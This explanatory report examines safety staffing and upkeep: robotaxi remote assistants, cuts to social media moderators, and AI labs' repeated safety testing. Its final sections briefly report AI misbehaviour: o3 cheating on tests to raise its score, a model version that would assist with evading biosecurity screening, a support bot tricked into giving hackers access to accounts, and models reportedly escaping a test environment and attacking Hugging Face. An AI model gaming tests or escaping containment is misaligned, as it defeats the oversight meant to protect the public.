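Hiring enough assistants for the worst day would be expensive. In the invented fleet, doubling the reserve from 16 assistants to 32 would cost about $4.2 million a year at $30 an hour, and the larger team could still handle a rise of only 53%. Taking cars off the road early is probably cheaper. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. If they have too much to do, it makes fewer cars available, brings in more assistants or passes work to another centre.

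### What the companies would not disclose

At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but kept the right to withhold similar figures in future. San Francisco still didn't know where the cars had stopped or for how long, information it says it needs for planning.

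In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that rate, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many assistants a fleet needs.

The companies gave several reasons. Waymo wrote that the number of requests reveals little about its cars' performance, since the cars resolve most questions themselves, and that competitors could use the figure to track its progress. May Mobility wrote that companies define these measures differently, so comparing them could mislead. These reasons have some force, but companies could still give their figures to a regulator in confidence.

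Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, because its cars have become better at going around them. This is an indirect sign of progress, since the figures are shares of all sessions and don't show whether the total number of sessions fell.

Markey's report also criticises differences in how quickly signals travel between car and assistant. The average delay from car to assistant ranges from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. Waymo's delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

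These delays probably matter less than the report implies. Research it cites found that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but an assistant who only answers questions already takes seconds to read and reply. Waymo's overseas centres add a tenth of a second, while some cars in the blackout stood still for more than two minutes. Tesla's missing figure is more worrying, because its assistants sometimes drive the car.

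The companies also have different licence rules. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine licence, and the company trains them in American road rules. The other companies require a US licence, except for a few Motional assistants who can't get one because of a disability. Markey sees Waymo's policy as a safety risk, but neither his report nor the letters compare the accuracy of assistants in the two countries. Moving the work abroad may reduce wages, in which case it would be a substitution, but there is too little evidence to call it erosion.

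Remote assistants need regular coaching and checks to stay accurate, and the ratio of cars to assistants doesn't reflect this upkeep. Waymo says it recertifies all of its assistants every six months, coaches them monthly and checks samples of their work. It measures how accurate and how fast their answers are. A company could save money by doing less of this while keeping the same number of people on duty.

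### Wrong advice about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, with nobody inside, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had its stop arms out, so drivers had to wait. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

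All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His report cites this case as a reason for doubt, and the case does show a limit to that assurance. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. Rejecting an answer is much harder when the software requested it because its own confidence was low. Here the car was already doing the right thing, and the human check made it less safe.

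Markey's report also raises the possibility that the assistant had no US licence or saw outdated images. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the case isn't evidence against using staff in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer, and having more assistants would have helped only if this one was rushed.

Software, as well as remote advice, contributed to Waymo's trouble with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 cars because their software could make them stop for a bus and then set off too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated the cars by then, but the Austin case happened a month later.

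On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars have broken school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

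*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. Its cars may have improved since then, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

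## What happened when social media platforms cut their human moderators?

Social media platforms pay moderators to judge posts that users report or software flags. Moderators work through a queue, as remote assistants for driverless cars do, but a late answer from a moderator doesn't leave a car stopped in the road. Twitter, now called X, cut many of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and didn't replace them. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have instead been giving moderators' work to AI.

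### Twitter kept most of its moderators and lost its engineers

In June 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered Twitter's owner to disclose how many safety staff it had before and after the purchase. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) summarises the answers. The company gave an incomplete first reply and supplied some of the information after the deadline.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
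|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

Twitter's workforce shrank from 8,000 to 1,500, according to eSafety, but its total number of employed and contracted moderators fell by only 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356. Most of the moderators were contractors. Twitter cut a much larger share of its safety engineers, who typically build and update the software that finds abuse, so it had made a deep cut in upkeep.

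Twitter users who reported hateful conduct waited longer for a response. The median wait rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. Twitter had no software to detect hate in direct messages and relied entirely on user reports, which may be why the wait grew more there.

The moderators also seem to have had more work. eSafety lists about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the purchase and 830,000 in the seven months after it. The daily rate rose 23%, from roughly 3,100 to 3,800. eSafety presents these as Australian figures, while the staff numbers are global. If reports rose as much elsewhere, each remaining moderator had about 42% more to handle, so cutback and dilution occurred together.

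There is little sign that moderators became more lenient. Twitter found hateful conduct in 0.86% of the reports before the purchase and 0.75% afterwards, a difference eSafety didn't consider significant.

### Did the cuts cause the rise in hate speech?

Hate speech on Twitter increased at about the time of the purchase and stayed high. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, collected English-language posts containing slurs and used software to remove those that didn't seem abusive. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were harmful. The weekly number of these posts was about 50% higher from the purchase until June 2023 than earlier in 2022. General activity rose by only 8%, so hate speech grew by roughly 38% relative to overall activity. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, by 260%, compared with 42% for racist slurs and about 30%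 for homophobic ones.

It is hard to blame the staff cuts for the initial rise, because Hickey and colleagues found that hate speech started to increase just before Musk took over, when the old staff were still in place. They suggest that users may have posted more of it because they expected looser moderation. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The share of their posts that contained hate speech quadrupled immediately after the purchase, which is probably too fast for a backlog of reports or an outdated filter to explain.

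Reinstated accounts can't explain the first jump either, because Twitter didn't announce its general amnesty until 25 November. They could have helped keep hate speech high afterwards. According to media reports, Twitter reinstated 62,000 accounts, including 75 with more than a million followers. Twitter told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, which the regulator understands to mean accounts in Australia. Twitter had suspended 194 of them for hateful conduct, and it gave none of the returning accounts extra scrutiny.

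Twitter also changed its rules to leave some hateful posts online but show them to fewer people, a policy it called "freedom of speech, not reach". This policy would increase the number of hateful posts even on a fully staffed platform, so a count of posts can't distinguish poor enforcement from a deliberate choice. Exposure is a better measure. Twitter said that posts it had labelled as hateful received 81% less reach, and that it had labelled more than 700,000 by July 2023. But Hickey and colleagues found that the average hateful post received 13% more likes after the purchase, and total likes on such posts rose by 70%. Any limits Twitter placed on the reach of hateful posts were therefore not enough to reduce overall engagement with them.

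Spam might be a better test of the effect of losing engineers, since software catches most of it. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks had been declining in 2022 but started to rise after the purchase, and randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots. However, the activity of accounts that appeared to be working together didn't change significantly.

Staff cuts, rule changes and reinstated accounts could all have kept hate speech high after the first weeks, and no published study has separated their effects. The slower responses are therefore the best evidence that the cuts weakened protection.

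### How much protection was there to lose?

Twitter was removing little hate speech even before the cuts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, five weeks before the purchase. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them in eight languages. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. After accounting for other differences between tweets, the study found that Twitter was 29 percentage points more likely to remove a scam than an ordinary tweet, and 17 points more likely to remove adult content. The difference was close to zero for hateful tweets, even those that called for violence.

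This study's results partly reflect Musk's Twitter. He owned the company for about four of the five months in which it could have removed those tweets, and the amnesty may have brought some of them back. But earlier figures were no better. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found Twitter had removed 3.6% of hateful English tweets after a month, and leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

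Staff cuts do less damage when a safeguard is already weak. If moderators remove one hateful post in five, dismissing an eighth of the moderators would raise the number of hateful posts left online by only about 3%, assuming that removals fall in proportion to staff. That change would be very hard to detect in a count of hateful posts, although it would matter to the people those posts attack.

### Meta changes its rules and then its reviewers

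Meta also loosened its enforcement before it replaced many reviewers. In January 2025 it planned to use fewer outside fact-checkers, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. To take down fewer harmless posts, it focused its own searches that year on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud.

TechRound reports that bullying content then rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, or about 100 more views per million. Violent and graphic material rose to roughly 0.09%, and Meta attributed this partly to adjusting its filters to avoid wrongful removals. These increases followed a change of policy, so they shouldn't count as evidence about the effects of replacing human moderators with AI.

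In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and reduce its use of outside moderation companies. These include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still write the rules, evaluate the AI and make the most serious decisions, such as whether to report someone to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a system has to outperform existing methods consistently in every test before it takes over.

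In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that they included staff from its integrity teams, which deal with harmful content. Meta had planned a second round for November, and executives had considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cancelled that round the evening before the first one began, according to SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) attributes the cancellation to AI agents achieving less than Meta expected. Meta had planned the cuts before it knew whether AI could do the work. Because the plan covered work across the company, it doesn't show how well AI moderates content.

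### Ninety percent of what?

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was speeding up the change. Some later accounts said that AI would replace 90% of its reviewers. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) is one example, but the article under that headline describes a share of review tasks. The article credits the Financial Times, although Axios is credited above it.

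The 90% refers only to reviews of certain types of content. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, AI had already taken over half of all requests for human review and would handle nine in ten tasks of some types by the end of the year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, also says human review fell by more than 90% for some content. It dates the takeover of the first half of requests to 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. On either date, Meta had moved quickly, given that in March it described a change lasting several years.

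When human reviews fall by 90%, the work may fall by much less, because AI is likely to take the easy cases first. Suppose a team handles 100,000 cases a day, of which 90,000 take one minute each and 10,000 take five. The easy cases need 90,000 minutes and the hard ones 50,000. If AI takes all the easy cases, human reviews fall by 90% but the work falls by only 64%. A company could cut the team by 64% and still give each hard case five minutes. If it cut the team by 80%, each hard case would get less than three minutes.

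### Employees' accounts and Meta's averages

In November 2026 several Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation had become a mess. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of them "cut by at times half or two-thirds". That wording implies that some teams kept only a third of their staff, but *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the same teams as having half or two-thirds of their former staff.

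The employees said that the AI often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left up. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. It also said that users could appeal.

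If both accounts are accurate, the AI may be better at routine cases and worse at the unusual ones that reach employees. The employees are few and anonymous, and they have just seen colleagues lose their jobs, so their accounts can't establish how common the errors are. Meta also has an interest in the result, and its 13% figure is an average that could hide a serious loss.

In an invented example, a platform has a million cases, of which 10,000 are serious, such as credible threats. Human moderators make mistakes in 5% of the serious cases and 5% of the rest.

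| Kind of case | Number of cases | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 49,500 | 41,500 |
| Serious | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 43,500 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but four times as many in serious cases. Meta's statement doesn't suggest that its systems behave this way, or rule it out. Very rare cases are even harder to test. If one case in 100,000 involves a new kind of abuse, a test on 10,000 random cases has a 90% chance of including none.

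Some of Meta's more specific results concern serious harm. Meta says that in early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It says another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and a third cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Better scam detection also fits the general pattern, because software can compare an account's location, password changes and edits faster than a person can. But these are Meta's best examples, and they provide little evidence of how well the systems handle threats, harassment or hate, where meaning depends more on context.

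Figures on language coverage can hide a loss in the same way. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. A system can cover a language without understanding it well, but in some places AI would be replacing almost no human moderators. APC says that when anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language. A mediocre AI system might have caught more harmful posts than they could.

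A mistake also does more harm the longer it lasts. If AI makes 13% fewer wrongful removals, but cuts to the appeals team double the time it takes to reverse each one, the total time that harmless posts spend offline rises by 74% (0.87 × 2 = 1.74). The Guardian's sources said getting an error corrected had become much harder, even for users who knew someone at Meta.

AI can also fail in ways that human staff rarely do. Hutchinson reports that hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot into giving them access. A con artist who fools one human support worker must usually start again with the next, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI system will probably work on every copy until someone fixes the flaw.

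### Can AI moderate without people?

Tonneau and colleagues offer independent evidence on this, at least for hate speech. They tested their labelled tweets on several classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. None could find most of the hate speech without also flagging many harmless posts. Results were worst in non-European languages. The classifiers often confused hate speech with posts that were merely rude, or that quoted a slur to criticise it.

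Automated moderation is difficult partly because hateful tweets are rare. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, or 2,900 in a million. A classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 2,320 hateful tweets and 9,971 others. If a platform removed every flagged tweet, about four in five removals would be of harmless tweets.

The same classifiers were good at ranking tweets for human review. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest. A moderator finds one hateful tweet in every 345 when reading at random, and one in every 22 when reading only that top group. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using AI to select posts for human moderators to judge.

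Their results don't refute Meta's, because Meta trained its models on its own reviewers' past decisions, and the AI is taking over cases from a queue that users and software have already filtered, where violations are much more common. Even the trained annotators in the study agreed only moderately on where hate begins, so some of what a company counts as an AI mistake may be a difference of opinion.

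An AI trained on human decisions becomes harder to update and check as reviewers leave, because the company has fewer fresh decisions to use. The remaining staff may also lose their skill if they rarely judge cases unaided. Meta says it monitors every system continuously after launch. According to heise, Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company had too few measures of performance for such a fast change, which Meta denies.

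### Moderators by language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their number of moderators for each EU language and the error rates of their automated tools. Headcounts are useful mainly when considered with the amount of content and the quality of the software. Tonneau and colleagues simulated what different numbers of moderators could achieve on Twitter if AI sent them the posts most likely to be hateful and widely seen. In the simulation, preventing a large share of users' contact with hateful tweets took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

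Twitter's reported moderation staff would have prevented an average of 24.5% of that contact across six languages. English, French and German speakers would have had meaningful protection, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers would have had almost none. The simulation assumed slower and more careful review than platforms probably use, so actual protection may have been better. But it shows how a platform can look adequately staffed overall while some languages go nearly unprotected. Cutting staff evenly across languages would preserve that imbalance.

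Published error rates also need careful reading. If a platform counts only the removals it reverses on appeal as errors, the rate leaves out harmless posts it removed whose authors never appealed, and harmful posts it never removed. The rate also falls when the platform makes appeals harder, because fewer users succeed. A fair comparison over several years would need a consistent counting method, the number of moderators, and the number of posts in each language.

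### TikTok closes moderation teams in Europe

*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok cut whole teams in 2025, dismissing about 300 moderators in London, 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. On 1 July 2026, TikTok announced plans to eliminate 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there, mostly in the trust and safety department, which serves Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. Israel also reports job losses in Spain and says that TikTok and Meta are moving some of the work to countries with lower costs, which would mean that the AI accounts for only part of the saving.

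TikTok defends its move to AI by pointing out that software already makes most removals. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them automatically. That leaves up to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, that software didn't remove by itself, and these may well include many of the hardest cases. The 97% is a share of the videos TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how many harmful videos stayed up or how many harmless ones came down.

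The Irish union Data-CWU objected more to the loss of expertise than to the number of jobs lost. In an open letter, it said the threatened jobs included those of people who write TikTok's rules, experts in particular languages and countries, and specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. In its announcements, Meta promises to keep people in these kinds of roles. A platform that automates routine reviews may still need specialists to notice new dangers and write rules for them, so cutting reviewers and specialists together is riskier than cutting reviewers alone.

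In July 2026, the month TikTok announced the Irish cuts, the European Commission accused it of failing to protect children on its platform. The accusation suggests that TikTok was reducing its safety staff when the regulator already thought its protection inadequate. The cuts had not yet taken effect, so they can't have led to the accusation.

### Sparing people the worst material

One good reason to automate moderation, apart from saving money, is that it can spare people from viewing disturbing material. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, told Elton that the work meant watching terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and cruelty to animals. Much of this work goes to low-paid contractors. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta's long-time contractor in Africa, Sama, has faced accusations of running a sweatshop.

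Heer quotes another writer, Charles Arthur, who says critics object when moderation traumatises people and also object when AI takes over the work and people lose their jobs. Heer replies that Meta created the problem by building platforms too large to manage well. Both points seem right, but neither is a basis for deciding which cases a machine should handle.

Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it considers better suited to AI. The case for replacing moderators with software is probably strongest here, because recognizing graphic images depends little on language, and nobody has to review the images that software removes. Insults, threats and satire depend more on context, and reading them is usually less distressing than watching violence. A company that mainly wanted to protect its moderators would automate the review of graphic material first and keep people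 for the rest.

But automation could make the job worse for the moderators who remain. If AI handles the harmless and obvious cases and passes on only the most disturbing ambiguous ones, moderators will spend more of each shift on those. They would then need more breaks and support, so part of the savings should pay for both.

### Cuts at companies that could afford moderators

Twitter cut moderators as part of a drastic reduction in its whole workforce, but Meta is one of the most profitable companies in the world, with a market value of $1.4 trillion according to 凤凰网科技. The outlet reports that four people familiar with Meta's plans told the Financial Times that AI moderation could save the company billions of dollars a year. Sources said the savings would help pay for Meta's heavy spending on AI researchers and data centres. Meta denies that cost is the reason for the plans.

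Whichever account is right, a company can be under cost pressure without being short of money. Every dollar it spends on moderators is a dollar it can't spend on AI, and managers who believe AI will determine the company's future will find moderators hard to justify. Competition adds to the pressure. WYSU (2025) reported that Meta had spent years trying to use AI to move faster as competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap grew.

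Effective moderation can be affordable. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter could have prevented 80% of users' exposure to hateful English tweets for about 1.3% of its yearly revenue, if AI selected posts for moderators to review and the moderators earned $20 an hour. Doing the same in all eight languages studied would have cost 7.9% of revenue, because classifiers work poorly in some languages, which then need many more moderators. German alone would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under German law at the time.

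They conclude that fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. If moderating English tweets costs 1.3% of that revenue, it pays for itself only when it lowers the yearly chance of the maximum fine by at least 13 percentage points. A company that thinks regulators are unlikely to act would save money by leaving the posts up.

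## Do AI labs keep up their safety testing from one release to the next?

AI labs do much of their safety testing in bursts, before each new model is released. They measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Red-teamers look for ways around the model's safeguards, and outside organisations run their own tests. The results apply mainly to that model, so the lab has to pay for most of the work again at the next release.

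### Why old results don't carry over

A new model can lack a protection that its predecessor had. In October 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version with the separate biological classifiers switched off, so that only the model's own training could prevent misuse. This version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, a gap that SecureBio had not seen in earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

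Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the gap would probably not have exposed the public to much danger. But a lab that relied on its results for GPT-6 Astra would have missed that one layer of protection had been lost.

Even models that a lab launches on the same day can need separate assessments. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI systems but rated GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The two models had the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks.

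Labs also have to keep writing new tests, because old ones become too easy or leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then built its own test from recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

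### Four releases in eleven weeks

OpenAI released new or updated models four times between 3 September and 17 November 2026. It publishes its test results in system cards, which are safety reports on particular models. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and on news coverage and SecureBio's report.

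| OpenAI model | Launch in 2026 | Some of the testing | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested alignment; SecureBio tested biological risks | Launch day |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Late September, with an update in October | OpenAI tested the update for jailbreaks, deception and responses to mental health problems | 7 October, for the update |
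| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then cancelled | OpenAI's own tests raised safety concerns | No launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | SecureBio tested Astra over 18 days | Launch day |

Such a schedule leaves little slack. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 17 November. The process worked, since SecureBio found a gap and OpenAI fixed it. But SecureBio had only a week with the updated versions, and if its final report had revealed a serious problem, OpenAI would have had four days to respond or postpone the launch.

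Some outside results appear only after people are using a model. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out two weeks after GPT-6.2's launch. The institute had built a harder test, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both models broke into it with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but outsiders couldn't take them into account at launch.

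All of these dates concern one company, so they don't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives its testers more time.

### From six months to a few days

The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, while testers had only days to evaluate o3. People involved described the newer testing as less thorough. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and that testers also had fewer resources.

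The report also covered two kinds of testing that take particular effort. In the first, a lab works with outside experts and gives a model extra training on custom, specialised data to find out what someone determined to misuse it could get from it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for instance, gave such results for GPT-4o but not for newer models.

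The other concern was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that developers are still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In SecureBio's experience, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra behaved very differently from its replacement, which suggests that testing an early version is useful if someone tests the later one too.

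Many outlets repeated the report, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they relied on the same anonymous sources. A named organisation, the AI model tester METR, gives the report some support. According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR wrote in a blog post that it had less time to test o3 than it had for OpenAI's earlier o1. METR still found that o3 often cheated on tests to raise its score, so a short test can catch important problems, although METR said longer tests usually give more complete results.

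OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Those claims are believable for tests that consist of sending a model thousands of prompts and scoring the answers. Automation helps less when experts have to invent an attack or decide whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon.

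Suppose a team has a 10% chance each week of finding a particular weakness. Its chance of finding it within 26 weeks is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94%. If software lets the team do ten weeks' work in one, its chance of finding the weakness in a single week rises from 10% to 65%. To raise that chance to 94%, automation would have to make the team 26 times as fast.

Testing each model for less time doesn't necessarily mean less testing overall. A lab that tests 13 models for two weeks each spends as much time as one that tests a single model for 26 weeks. If each model differs only slightly from the last, the first lab might find just as many problems, and would find some of them in models that are less capable and therefore less dangerous. This argument is stronger for an update like October's to GPT-6 Sol and Luna than for o3, which was much more capable than its predecessors.

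### What labs promise to repeat

Labs write policies called safety frameworks, which set out the risks from dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

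Few companies had committed to regular testing, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for how often they promised to evaluate their models. Anthropic scored 100% because it promised to test both at fixed time intervals and after a set increase in computing power. Tests tied to computing power cover models that grow quickly, and tests at fixed intervals cover improvements that need little extra computing power, such as better tools. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

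Promises to check that safeguards still work were weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest scores, at 43% each, and six companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic committed to reviewing the performance of some safeguards "on a reasonable cadence", but didn't specify how often. Google DeepMind said it might update its safeguards after monitoring models in use, but didn't promise to test the safeguards at regular intervals.

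A company that retests only a model's capabilities won't learn whether users can now bypass the safeguards. It also needs a standard for deciding when a safeguard has become too weak. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a measurable one, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks may succeed. Without such a standard, a company can let a safeguard decay for a long time without breaking any promise.

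The scoring involved judgement, and it measured what companies wrote. A company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI, for example, reruns old jailbreaks on its new models. But written promises matter for recurring work, because a manager can much more easily drop a test that nobody outside the company expects than one the company has promised.

### How the promises have changed

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear explanation. For example, Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A shorter list of critical risks presumably means fewer tests to repeat.

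In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had required it to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, even if its rivals carried on. Stelling and colleagues had given the earlier promise only half marks, partly because Anthropic used weaker language about models it had already released. Dropping the promise reduced what the company had to do after a bad test result, though it didn't end any tests. Critics cited the decision in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that November.

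Several companies also reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival releases a riskier model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how these clauses developed up to October 2025.

| Company | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting the government | October 2024: might lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones; still in the May 2025 version |
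| OpenAI | 2023: no such clause | April 2025: may adjust its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: no such clause | February 2025: adopting its safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones; September 2025: removed that line but may still lower security if comparable public models have less |

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if anyone can already use an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a company that keeps its own strict safeguards pays for them without making the world much safer. OpenAI also promises to announce any change it makes under its clause and to remain more protective than the rival.

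Williams and colleagues reply that a company would struggle to tell whether a rival's model is really as capable or its safeguards weaker. Some risks also grow with the number of users. For example, if one company's chatbot gives harmful advice to people in a mental health crisis, a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to the same harm.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose companies treat a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, and measure each new model's effect against the risk just before its release. After ten such increases, total risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), and after fifteen it has more than doubled, although every company stayed within its own limit. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described. Williams and colleagues examine what the policies allow, so their work isn't evidence that any company has used such a clause.

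### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

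OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so there is no evidence of staff cuts. The two sides mostly disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

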